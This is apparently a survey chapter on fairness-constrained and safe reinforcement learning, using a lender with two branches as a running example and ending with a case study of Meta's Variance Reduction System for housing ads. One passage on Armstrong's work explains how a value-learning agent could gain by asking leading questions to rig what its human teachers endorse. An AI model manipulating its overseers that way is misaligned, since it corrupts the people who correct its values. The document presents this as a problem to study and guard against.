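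Under strict compliance, with almost no kills, every method earned a return about 16% below the unconstrained agent's 37. The loss therefore comes from avoiding kills in this game rather than from judging each episode separately. With one kill allowed, the per-episode and multiplier agents both lost a little under 3 points. These results come from a single game with three training runs per setting, so there is no reason to expect the same percentage in lending.

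Averages over people have the same weakness (section 2). In *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Marrero (2026) address it for the treatment of high blood pressure. They group patients by cardiovascular risk and push the whole range of outcomes for worse-off patients towards that of the best-performing patient in the group. They report that their method produced more quality-adjusted life years, and more consistent ones, than the methods they compared it with.

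### Confidence from a limited sample

Before release, a lender has to judge a policy from past applicants, and a policy can look fair on those by luck. Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, address this with an algorithm called RobinHood. It learns from existing records and treats each decision as separate, with no effect on later ones. The user writes each fairness requirement as a function g that is zero or negative when a policy θ is fair. For the lender this is

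$$g(\theta) = |a - b| - 0.1.$$

The user also chooses δ, the acceptable probability of getting an unfair policy.

RobinHood splits the records into two parts. It uses the first to search for a candidate policy, the one with the highest estimated reward among those it predicts will pass a later test. For that test, it uses only the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound U on g. If U is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". Philip Thomas, one of RobinHood's designers, and his colleagues call algorithms with this kind of guarantee *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's novels.

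An unfair policy has g above zero, so it can pass only if U is zero or less, which puts U below the true value of g. This happens with probability at most δ. The data are split because a search that used the test records would tend to pick policies that look fair on those particular records.

For the lender, with m test applicants in each branch, one of the bounds that Metevier and colleagues use gives

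$$U = |\hat a - \hat b| - 0.1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where the hats mark measured rates. If δ is 0.05 and the measured gap is 0.05, the candidate passes only with about 2,950 test applicants in each branch. At 50 applicants a month, that takes about five years. A candidate with no measured gap needs about 740, or fifteen months. A bound based on Student's t-test needs roughly half as many people but assumes that the averages follow a normal distribution. A small lender therefore has to choose policies well inside the limit, and gives up some profit to do so.

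"No solution found" can mean either that no fair policy exists or that there is too little data to confirm one. Metevier and colleagues prove that if some policy satisfies the fairness constraint by a margin, the probability of finding a solution approaches one as the amount of data grows. For equal opportunity, they also assume that the bank has unbiased estimates of repayment, despite the missing data on refused applicants (section 2).

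*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019) tested RobinHood on a tutoring system through a user study, on German credit records, and on reoffending data released by the news organisation ProPublica. In each case, RobinHood found fair policies that performed competitively with those from other algorithms. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) objects that the search method and the strict guarantee make RobinHood hard to scale to large data sets and may force severe trade-offs between performance and fairness. One NeurIPS reviewer of the 2019 paper thought it relied too heavily on the word "fair", since the algorithm guarantees whatever statistical property the user enters. The same is true of the other methods in this section.

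The guarantee also covers a single run. If a lender put twenty unfair candidates through separate tests, each with a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass with a probability of 64%. An examiner would need to know how many candidates failed before the one on the certificate. (There are also Bayesian versions of the test, which use a posterior probability in place of the confidence bound.)

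### While the program is still learning

A policy that is updated while in use may change every day, so testing it once before release is not enough. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses the term *safe exploration* only for learning in which every intermediate policy is safe, as well as the final one.

Many guarantees for learning algorithms are weaker than this, because they concern a running total. If $C_k$ is the expected cost of the policy in month k, there are two ways to add up the violations over K months:

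$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (C_k - d) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(C_k - d,\; 0).$$

For the alternating lender, the sum on the left returns to zero every second month, while the sum on the right grows by 0.6 a year. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, call the offsetting in the left sum a *cancellation of errors*. Existing bounds for multiplier methods allowed it, but theirs limits the sum on the right to growth of roughly √K, so four times as many months allow only about twice the total violation. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) found in simulations that errors do cancel with plain multiplier methods.

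Profit can cancel in the same way. A month in which the lender breaks the limit may earn more than the best permitted policy and make up for a poor month. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows that this extra reward is at most the shadow price times the amount over the limit. With the unequal rates, the lender earns 0.005 more than the best permitted policy's 0.515, which is within the bound of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

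A guarantee that holds throughout learning may still limit only an average. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) proves bounds that apply whenever learning stops, but in its basic setting they limit the average excess over all episodes so far. The algorithm deliberately underestimates how much of a resource unfamiliar actions use so that it will try them. In a separate setting, the paper caps total consumption across the whole learning process and requires the cap to hold with high probability, which suits a finite supply such as a tank of fuel.

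To keep every policy it uses fair, a program has to estimate the constraint pessimistically. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) does this for a limit ε on the difference between two groups' returns. At each episode, the program compares a high estimate for one group with a low estimate for the other, then swaps them, because underestimating both returns can make the difference look small. It permits only policies for which the difference stays within ε in both comparisons. Among these, it picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of the lender's reward. The margins around the estimates shrink as data accumulate, so more policies become available. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program never uses an unfair policy.

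The method must start with one policy known to be fair, with a gap ε₀ strictly below the limit. The program uses this policy until its estimates are good enough. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that without such a policy or any other knowledge of the environment, no program can avoid the risk of unfair decisions in the first episode. For lending, they suggest starting with a policy that approves everyone. The lender with two branches would then make 0.2 in A and lose 0.2 in B, for a profit of zero. Because its constraint concerns rates that it sets itself, the lender could instead start with a rate of 0.5 in both branches and earn 0.50.

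The theoretical bound on how long the program may have to rely on the starting policy is a worst case, and far too loose to plan with. With twelve steps per episode, two groups, ten credit scores and two actions, the main factors in the bound multiply to about 16 billion episodes, and a small margin between ε₀ and ε increases it further.

In a simulated loan market where refusals could lower the credit scores of the disadvantaged group, the program came close to zero violations and its performance improved steadily. A simpler program that treated its best estimates as correct lost less reward but violated the constraint often. Satija and colleagues also trained neural networks to steer small and large agents through a maze, starting from an unfair policy. The gap between the two groups was large early in training, and the methods then held the small agents back until the large ones had learned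 to reach the goal. As with the lender that cuts loans in A, the gap narrowed partly because the group that was doing better did worse.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that confines violations to an opening phase, in which the program estimates what is safe. The total violation in that phase has a fixed bound, and with high probability every later policy stays within the limits. If a lender used this method, the risk of violations would fall on the first applicants.

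### Which promise a legal duty calls for

Singh and colleagues suggest asking whether a good episode makes up for a bad one. It does for a power budget, so an average is the right target there. But good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. If a lender refuses a woman because of her group, its later compliance does nothing for her, so the ban on disparate treatment calls for a constraint that applies to every decision and sets a limit of zero on the use of group membership. The lender can meet this constraint in the narrow sense by keeping group membership out of the decision, although other data may still stand in for it.

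By contrast, an average is appropriate for duties about rates, since no single refusal can create a gap between groups. But the duty has to name a period. With equal numbers of applicants each month, the alternating lender approves 55% in A and 45% in B over a year. It meets a yearly limit of 0.1 on the gap but breaks the same limit six times when it is applied monthly. Any lender would find it hard to keep a monthly limit on the measured gap, because samples of 50 applicants are noisy (section 2).

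The duties in section 3 apply even while a program is still learning, so a lender that updates its policy while deciding real applications needs a guarantee that covers every policy it uses. Alternatively, it can learn from past records and release only policies that have passed a test of the constraint. Both approaches assume that future applicants resemble past ones.

Whether a policy is judged fair can also depend on who has the burden of proof. Under RobinHood, the lender must show from data that a policy is fair before using it. A court that requires proof of a violation puts the burden on the applicant. With 250 applicants in each branch and the same 95% bound, the lender cannot show that it is within the limit even if the measured gap is zero, and nobody can show a violation unless the measured gap exceeds about 0.27. At the lender's original gap of 0.2, neither side could prove its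 case, so the side with the burden of proof would lose.

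## How Bayesian updating changes beliefs, limits and weights

Bayes' rule updates the probabilities on which the lender's program acts, whereas a multiplier changes how heavily the program penalizes the gap. Researchers have applied Bayes' rule to four unknowns: how people respond to decisions, what the constraint is, how much each aim should count, and which group each person belongs to.

### Equal records, unequal estimates

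To estimate the share of borrowers who repay, the lender can express its prior as a *Beta distribution*, whose two parameters behave like counts of earlier loans. Beta(8, 2) has the weight of eight repaid loans and two defaults, with a mean of 0.8. The lender then adds new repaid loans to the first parameter and new defaults to the second. Suppose it starts with Beta(8, 2) in branch A and Beta(5, 5) in branch B, and borrowers in each branch then repay 12 of 20 loans.

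| Branch | Prior | Prior mean | Posterior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beta(8, 2) | 0.800 | Beta(20, 10) | 0.667 |
| B | Beta(5, 5) | 0.500 | Beta(17, 13) | 0.567 |

B's borrowers would have had to repay 15 loans out of 20 to get the estimate that A's borrowers got with 12. If the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 0.6, it goes on lending in A and stops in B. As long as the records stay equal, the difference between the estimates is 3/(10 + n) after n loans in each branch, so it takes 290 loans to shrink to 0.01. (A prior worth thousands of loans fades far more slowly, which causes trouble when the population changes.)

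Whether this is prejudice depends on where the ten earlier loans came from. If they are real loans from each branch, the posterior means are the observed rates, 20 out of 30 and 17 out of 30, and ignoring the older loans would waste data. If a manager made them up, B's borrowers are penalized for defaults that never happened. In one intermediate case, the lender used to charge higher interest in B, and some borrowers defaulted because of it. The counts are then accurate, but they partly reflect the lender's old terms.

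The lender can test a prior against new results. A record of 12 out of 20 is about twice as probable under Beta(5, 5) as under Beta(8, 2), which is weak evidence that the prior for A was too generous rather than that the prior for B was too harsh. The lender could also give both branches the same prior. Beta(6.5, 3.5), halfway between the two, yields 0.617 for each, with some loss of accuracy if the branches really differ. In lending, even an accurate group-specific prior is legally dangerous because using it is a form of disparate treatment.

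### Acting on a draw from the posterior

A lender that relies on the posterior mean stops lending in B, so it gets no more results there and its estimate stays at 0.567. *Posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, avoids this. Each month the program draws one repayment rate at random from the posterior and treats it as the true rate. The draw for B exceeds 0.6 in about 36% of months, compared with 78% for A, so the lender still makes some loans in B and learns from them. As results accumulate, the posterior narrows and the draws vary less.

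In a CMDP, the program draws a whole model of how the world responds. Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, assume that it already knows the states, the actions and the costs, but not the transition probabilities. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw a full set of transition probabilities from the posterior.
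2. Solve the CMDP for the drawn model, with the linear program over visit frequencies from section 4.
3. Follow the resulting policy, and update the posterior by Bayes' rule after every step.
4. Return to step 1 once this round has outlasted the previous one, or once the count of visits to some combination of state and action has doubled.

The drawn model may be infeasible even when the real problem is feasible. In such cases, an earlier algorithm ignored the constraints and maximised reward. Provodin and colleagues show how this can fail with an example in which one action keeps the system in a high-cost, high-reward state and another exits that state with probability 0.9, a value the algorithm doesn't know. The cost limit is so tight that the model is infeasible whenever the drawn probability is below 0.9. The earlier algorithm then stays in the state, never learns how often the other action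 works, and greatly exceeds the limit. Provodin and colleagues' algorithm instead heads for the state it has visited least, which gives it the missing information.

They prove a bound on the expected total of lost reward, and the same bound on the expected total violation of each constraint:

$$O\big(DS\sqrt{AT\log(AT)}\big)$$

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. D, the *diameter*, is the expected number of steps the quickest policy takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. Without the logarithm, the bound is of order DS√(AT). No algorithm can do better than √(DSAT), which also grows as √T.

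The bound gives a lender a weaker guarantee than it seems to. It averages over worlds drawn from the prior, so it guarantees little in a world to which the prior gave very low probability. It also applies only when T, the number of steps, is large. With ten states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and a policy that stays 0.1 below every limit, T must be at least about 20 billion, leaving out constants and logarithms. Provodin and colleagues define violation by adding up the excesses only in steps above the limit, but the bound cannot hold for that sum in general. A policy with a cost of 1 in half its steps and 0 in the rest meets an average limit of 0.5 exactly, yet its excesses add up to a quarter of T. The proof sketch uses the signed total, in which steps below the limit offset steps above it. In the paper's simulations on three small grids, the algorithm lost less reward than the older methods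 tested.

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, combine posterior sampling with a multiplier and a safety margin. In episode k, the program aims for a limit that is stricter than the real one:

$$J_C(\pi) \le d - \epsilon_k$$

In episode $k$, the program draws a model, finds the best policy for the current multiplier, and raises the multiplier if the policy's cost in the drawn model exceeds the limit minus a margin $\epsilon_k$, which shrinks roughly like 1/√k. The lost reward grows like √K over K episodes, while the expected total violation stays below a constant however long the program runs. Unlike the method of Satija and colleagues in section 5, the program does not need a safe policy to start from, but it requires as input a cost below the limit that a policy could achieve in every model the prior allows.

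This violation is again a signed total. With twelve steps per episode, ten credit scores and two actions, the margin $\epsilon_k$ starts at about 3,000, although an episode's constraint cost cannot exceed 12. The stricter limit would stay below zero for more than 60,000 episodes, and no policy can meet a negative limit. A real lender would have to use a much smaller margin and give up the guarantee.

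### Fairness under every plausible model

A lender that is unsure how the world works is also unsure how fair its policy is. Suppose a lender with two branches, A and B, can choose between two scoring formulas. The first favours reliable borrowers in one branch over those in the other by 0.2, and the lender thinks either branch is equally likely to be the favoured one. The second is certain to favour reliable borrowers in A by 0.05. If the lender averages its two models of the first formula into one, the gaps cancel and the formula looks perfectly fair, even though it is certain to favour one branch by 0.2.

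Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Fairness*, reverse the order. They measure unfairness under each model first and average afterwards:

$$f(\pi) = \int C(\pi,\theta)\, d\beta(\theta)$$

Here θ is a model, β is the posterior over models, and C is the policy's distance from *balance* under θ. A policy is balanced if, among people with the same true outcome, its decisions don't depend on group. This extends equal opportunity to people who would default. By this measure the first formula scores 0.2 and the second 0.05, so the lender would choose the second.

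Uncertainty can make exact fairness almost useless as a goal. Approving everyone with the same probability is always balanced, and Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that it may be the only policy balanced under every model, even when each model alone permits a better one. They therefore subtract a weighted penalty for expected unfairness from the decision-maker's utility and do not pursue the version with a hard limit. They also show that both ways of averaging approach true fairness as the posterior concentrates on the correct model. Their bound is loose at first. With two decisions, two groups and two outcomes, it allows errors of 0.01 in the posterior's two measures of accuracy to add as much as 0.32 to the unfairness summed over the eight combinations.

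The advantage should therefore be largest when data are scarce. In simulations with eight candidate models, the two methods earned the same utility, but the Bayesian one was less unfair until about a hundred observations had identified the right model. On ProPublica's reoffending data, Dimitrakakis and colleagues found that the Bayesian method did better only when fairness had some weight. In a further test, the program learned a prisoner's outcome only if it chose release. The Bayesian method then did better even when fairness had no weight, probably because it tracked its own uncertainty. They measured fairness on 1,214 held-out records, a sample they call rather small. The program also planned only one step ahead, because planning for all its future beliefs takes too much computation.

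### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lenders face the same problem with the applicants they refuse (section 2). *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* distinguishes this *feedback uncertainty* from *prediction uncertainty*, the margin of error around an individual's estimate. Together they drive the cycle from section 1, because estimates for a group with few past loans have wide margins of error, so a cautious lender refuses its members again.

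One remedy is to approve an applicant if the top of the margin, not the estimate itself, clears the threshold:

$$\text{approve if } \hat{p} + \Delta > \text{threshold}$$

For B, the estimate is 0.567 with a 95% margin of about 0.17, so the upper bound is about 0.74 and lending continues. The paper presents this rule as different from affirmative action because it responds to uncertainty, not group membership. But the rule can approve one applicant and refuse another who is more likely to repay, which Jabbari and colleagues' definition in section 2 forbids. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, it approves an applicant at 0.45 ± 0.20 and refuses one at 0.58 ± 0.01.

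The paper also discusses the legal risk of exploring at random. Two applicants with the same file may get different answers, and someone the model expects to repay may be refused for the sake of learning. The benefit may also come late. In an earlier simulation that the paper cites, random strategies overtook a fixed rule only at step 50, or after more than four years of monthly decisions.

The paper's simulation covers ten quarters of lending. Three methods explore by lending to some uncertain applicants to learn about them. One selects them at random, one in proportion to their chance of repaying, and one only if their margin of error crosses the threshold. A fourth method trains the model on an estimate of what refused applicants would have done. With moderate bias in the historical data, the fourth method greatly reduced the differences between groups with little or no loss of profit.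 The three exploring methods differed little from a lender that did not explore, which is weak support for the idea that targeted exploration makes lending fairer.

Even the good result is hard to interpret. The paper defines utility so that refusing a good borrower counts as a loss, but its training formula adds the loan's expected profit to the score for each refusal. A program could raise that score just by predicting higher repayment for everyone.

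### Learning the constraint from examples

Sometimes people can't write a constraint down but can demonstrate how to obey it. In *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, a program infers the limits an expert respects from the expert's behavior. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an agent looking for the shortest path across a grid. The program first plans the direct route. The expert never takes that route, so the program marks a region on it as forbidden and plans again, repeating until its path matches the expert's.

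Several combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. If a loan officer never lends to applicants under 21, there may be a rule against it, or such loans may lose money. Most methods assume that the reward is known and attribute the rest of the behaviour to constraints. This assumption is dangerous for a lender. If staff used to avoid a profitable postcode because of who lived there, profit cannot explain the avoidance, and the program will infer a constraint against lending there.

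Examples of bad behaviour help a program infer constraints. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have a person sort examples into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and say roughly how far apart the groups are. For each feature of a situation, the program estimates whether the feature is a constraint and how large the penalty is for breaking it. It repeatedly changes either whether one feature counts as a constraint or, slightly, the size of one penalty. If the change explains the person's ranking better, the program keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps the change with a probability that falls as the explanation gets worse. The values it holds over many steps approximate the posterior distribution over constraints and penalties.

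The distances between groups matter because a ranking alone doesn't show how much worse one example is than another. In one test, the true penalties for entering two regions were 10 and 100. Papadimitriou and Brown report that their method recovered constraints of such different severity more accurately than earlier methods did. The method still outputs fixed penalties, which are poorly suited to a legal prohibition (section 4).

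*Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling* separates learning the rule from using it. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (a different Balakrishnan from the one behind SCALES), start with a teaching phase, in which the program tries actions and a teacher marks each one as allowed or not. After release, the program gets rewards but no further feedback on the rule. For every option, it draws one estimate of the reward and one of whether the option is allowed, and picks the option with the highest

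$$\sigma \times \text{reward} + (1-\sigma) \times \text{permission}.$$

The test used film recommendations, with invented rules about which genres suit which ages. These figures are for 50,000 recommendations made after 50,000 teaching examples, in which options were chosen at random. Regret is the average per recommendation.

| Weight on reward, σ | Rules broken | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.289 |
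| 0.25 | 7 | 0.245 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.205 |
| 0.75 | 2,582 | 0.183 |
| 1 | 27,541 | about 0.18 |

An agent that was given the rules and always obeyed them had a regret of 0.222. The program with σ = 0.25 came close to this while breaking very few rules. When the program chose its own teaching examples by Thompson sampling, it learned the rules less well and broke 322 of them even at σ = 0. This may be because it soon stopped trying options that looked forbidden, and so got little information about where the boundary lay.

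In the film test, rewards rarely conflicted with the rules. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the program could get more reward only by breaking the rule, and at σ = 0.25 it did so for about 75 of every 1,000 patients. Because σ is a fixed weight, that rate does not fall. The program's beliefs about the rule also stop changing when teaching ends, so they would not reflect a new law.

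### Learning the weights by asking people

Instead of fixing σ or a similar weight in advance, designers can keep a posterior over it. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, first learn a separate reward function from each of several experts' demonstrations, and then ask a person how to combine them. Each question shows two complete runs of the program and asks which is better. The standard model for the answers, called Bradley–Terry, makes the better-scoring run the more likely choice:

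$$P(\text{run 1 preferred} \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot r_1}}{e^{\,w \cdot r_1} + e^{\,w \cdot r_2}}$$

Here w is the list of weights, and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards the two runs collected. The program multiplies the prior over w by this probability for every answer so far, trains on the average weights under the new posterior, and asks again. It picks the pair of runs that will rule out the most weights, whichever answer it gets.

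Suppose the lender's program gives equal probability to two weights on the gap, 0.05 and 0.15. A manager is asked to choose between approval rates of 0.6 and 0.4, which earn 0.52, and equal rates of 0.5, which earn 0.50. The unequal rates score 0.01 higher under the first weight and 0.01 lower under the second. If people choose the better option 73% of the time when scores differ by this much, a choice of equal rates raises the probability of the larger weight from 0.50 to 0.73. The average weight rises from 0.10 to 0.123, and the lender's gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.077. A choice of unequal rates instead widens the gap to 0.123, which breaks the limit of 0.1. Asking people is a good way to settle a preference, but a legal limit has to be enforced regardless of their answers.

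In one experiment, an agent in a burning room had 75 steps to help six lost people and fight a fire. It was rewarded from the start for time spent at the extinguisher and learned the value of helping from demonstrations. After 10 questions it consistently saved everyone but spent less time on the fire than it could have, and after 25 it came close to the intended balance. A simple rule that always put people first gave all the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when a person hesitates or changes her mind. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that no technical method can decide whose values the program should learn.

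### When a weight differs from a probability

MORAL trains on average weights. An average of 0.5 on each of two reward functions could mean that both count equally in a settled compromise, or that one of them is right and nobody knows which. Armstrong (2020), in *Probabilities, weights, sums*, points out that an agent that will learn nothing more about its reward function maximises 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂ in either case. Suppose that the lender can choose between three lending rules, and that R₁ and R₂ reflect two readings of a new law.

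| Lending rule | Score under R₁ | Score under R₂ | 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The lender should choose Z whether the 0.5 is a probability or a weight. Suppose a court will announce the right reading next month, and waiting loses the lender 1 point. If the 0.5 is a probability, the lender should wait, choose X or Y after the ruling, and end up with 9 points. If it is a weight, the ruling doesn't affect the choice, so the lender should choose Z now.

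An agent that learns its values from people can also have a motive to manipulate how they teach it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) attributes this to a conflict between following current values and learning future ones. Suppose that the best achievable score is 10 under R₁ but only 4 under R₂. A manager would endorse R₁ half the time if asked a neutral question and 90% of the time if asked a leading one, and R₂ otherwise. The expected final score is 7 with the neutral question and 9.4 with the leading one, so a program that plans ahead to maximize that score would ask the leading question.

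*Probabilities, weights, sums* proposes requiring an "unriggable" learning process, in which no choice by the agent can change the expected result of the learning. The leading question violates this requirement because it moves the expected probability of R₁ from 0.5 to 0.9. MORAL avoids the incentive to rig the learning in a simpler way, since a separate rule picks its questions and its training doesn't account for how the answers will change the weights. The incentive would return if one reward-maximising program both chose the questions and acted on the answers.

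### Estimating who belongs to which group

A lender can't measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to them. In the United States, lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask applicants their race or ethnicity, as the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains. The CFPB instead estimated both with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which applies the calculation from section 1 to census data. The CFPB reports that surname and address together predict race better than either alone.

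For surname s, place g and group r, the formula is

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}.$$

P(r | s) comes from a census table of surnames. According to *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023), the table lists 162,254 names and covers 90% of the US population. P(g | r) is the share of group r's national population that lives in place g. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white, 30% are Black and 10% are Hispanic, and a certain postcode is home to 2 in every 100,000 white people, 10 in every 100,000 Black people and 4 in every 100,000 Hispanic people.

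| Group | From surname | Per 100,000 in postcode | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 2 | 1.2 | 26% |
| Black | 0.30 | 10 | 3.0 | 65% |
| Hispanic | 0.10 | 4 | 0.4 | 9% |

Few other countries publish such tables, which is why researchers use BISG mostly in the United States, as *ℓBISG* (2026) notes.

BISG assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each group (section 1). This assumption is false, and *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) shows that it produces systematic errors. The errors tend to have the same sign within a subpopulation, so they don't cancel out in a larger sample. The paper reduces them with voter records that show which surnames occur where. *STRATA* (2025) cites an overall error rate of 15.1% on Florida voters when BISG assigns each person to a single group, and BISG almost never identifies people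 in the "other" category.

An error rate of 15% for individuals often prevents a good estimate of the gap, though not always. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proves that the standard estimate is biased unless the outcome is independent of race given surname, address and the other recorded facts. A lender that discriminates by race between neighbours with the same surname breaks this condition.

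Suppose the lender merges its branches and no longer knows anyone's group. It still approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. BISG gives half the applicants an 80% chance of belonging to B and the other half a 20% chance, and these probabilities are correct. The lender approves 44% of the first half and 56% of the second. If it counts each applicant towards both groups in proportion to the probabilities, it gets approval rates of 53.6% for A and 46.4% for B. The true gap is 0.2, but the measured gap is 0.072, which is within the limit of 0.1. A multiplier updated using this measurement would fall to zero.

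Assigning each applicant to the more likely group gives a gap of 0.12, which is also too low. If approval depends only on group, the lender can calculate that its first method captures only 36% of any gap, and divide 0.072 by 0.36 to recover the true gap of 0.2. Real approvals also depend on income and credit history, which vary with surname and postcode, so the correction would also have to model those relationships. *STRATA* cites research finding that errors of this kind distorted measured approval gaps in real small-business lending by up to 43%.

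## Meta's housing advertisements, a case supervised by a court

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), the fixed policy from section 1, adjusts bids in the company's advertising auctions. For housing advertisements in the United States, VRS applies BISG, the surname-and-address method from section 6, to the audience. A federal court in New York supervised the system until June 27, 2026. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested VRS from outside Meta in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, and they call it the first change of its kind.

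### The lawsuit and the settlement

Two choices determine who sees an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram. In *targeting*, the advertiser describes the people who may see it. In *delivery*, Meta's software picks among those people, partly by predicting who will click. Criticism began with targeting. Nearly six years before the court-supervised settlement, ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing marketers exclude African Americans and others. A private settlement in 2019 restricted the targeting options for housing, but delivery can skew an audience even when the targeting is neutral.

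HUD filed an administrative complaint about both in August 2018, and Meta later chose to have a federal court decide the charge. The Justice Department sued on June 21, 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. The department's announcement, *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, calls the suit the department's first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint alleged discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin.

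Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time. It gave up a tool that let housing advertisers reach people who resembled their existing customers. It also agreed to build the VRS, which would cover only sex and estimated race.

The agreement gave the parties until mid-December 2022 to agree on numerical targets, and would have lapsed at the end of the year if they failed. In the meantime they met every month, and Meta reported how well the system was performing. They reached agreement in January 2023, after a short extension. Because the negotiators had already seen test results, they could choose targets that Meta was able to meet. This avoids an infeasible constraint, but the targets probably reflect what the engineering could achieve as well as what the law requires. They are looser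 for race than for sex, for instance, although the Fair Housing Act makes no such distinction.

### What the system measures

An *impression* is one display of an advertisement to one person. The VRS compares two shares for each group g:

$$E_g = \frac{\text{impressions of any ad shown to eligible people in } g}{\text{impressions of any ad shown to all eligible people}}, \qquad D_g = \frac{\text{impressions of this ad shown to } g}{\text{all impressions of this ad}}$$

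The *eligible ratio*, $E_g$, covers the past 30 days and everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting. The *delivery ratio*, $D_g$, covers the advertisement itself. The *variance*, which has nothing to do with the statistical term, is half the sum of the differences:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|$$

The variance is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match. This invented advertisement has a variance of 10%.

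| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Black | 15% | 8% | 7 points |
| Hispanic | 15% | 13% | 2 points |
| Other | 10% | 9% | 1 point |

A small group can lose a large share of its impressions even when the variance is only 10%. If the whole shortfall fell on Black users, they would get 5% of the impressions instead of 15%. Relative to each group's eligible ratio, Black users would then receive impressions at 0.29 times the rate for white users, far below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule (section 3).

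The eligible ratio also counts impressions, not people. Suppose that 600 women and 400 men fit the targeting, and that in a month each woman sees 40 advertisements and each man sees 90. Women then account for 24,000 of 60,000 impressions, so their eligible ratio is 40% although they are 60% of the people. Counting impressions makes some sense, because Meta can't show many advertisements to someone who rarely opens the app. But if earlier delivery favoured men, the baseline reflects that imbalance. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, recommends goals that don't depend on past delivery.

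Meta takes gender from people's profiles and estimates race with BISG. To protect individuals, it adds random noise to the counts for each group, a technique called *differential privacy*. For Gaussian noise, Timmaraju and colleagues give a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon},$$

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, chosen here for illustration, σ is about 10 impressions. The system adds fresh noise to every batch of impressions, so the errors accumulate. With batches of 100, the error in a group's count is typically about 17 after 300 impressions, or 5.6% of the total, and about 97 after 10,000 impressions, or 1%. The system therefore has much less reliable information about small advertisements than about large ones.

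### How the system changes a bid

Each time a person is about to reach an advertising slot, Meta holds an auction among the candidate advertisements. An advertisement's total bid is the advertiser's bid plus a score for quality. For each housing advertisement, the VRS intervenes as follows:

1. It retrieves a numerical summary of the user, which Meta computes without data on gender or race, and the *sign* of the advertisement's latest variance for each group. The sign shows whether a group has had too few impressions or too many.
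2. A controller for gender and a separate controller for race each choose between raising the bid and leaving it alone.
3. The two choices count as equal votes, and a tie means no adjustment. With two controllers, the bid rises only if both choose to raise it.
4. A raise multiplies the advertiser's part of the bid by a fixed factor. The engineers set the factor from past auctions, at a level that would have lifted a housing advertisement to the top about 40% of the time.
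5. The auction goes ahead, and the system updates its counts after each batch of impressions.

A second version replaces every "no adjustment" with a decrease, so a tie would apparently lower the bid. The system lowers bids by a factor that sends the advertisement to the bottom about 85% of the time.

The engineers train each controller on simulated auctions with random adjustments. The reward for a batch is the number of impressions that went to groups that had received too few, minus the number that went to groups that had received too many. If women have had too few and 7 of the next 10 impressions go to women, the reward is 4. The program has no data on which seven people were women. It fits a neural network that scores each user summary so that the scores in a batch add up to the batch's reward. The engineers also reuse every batch with the signs reversed, so that the network is trained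 equally on corrections in both directions.

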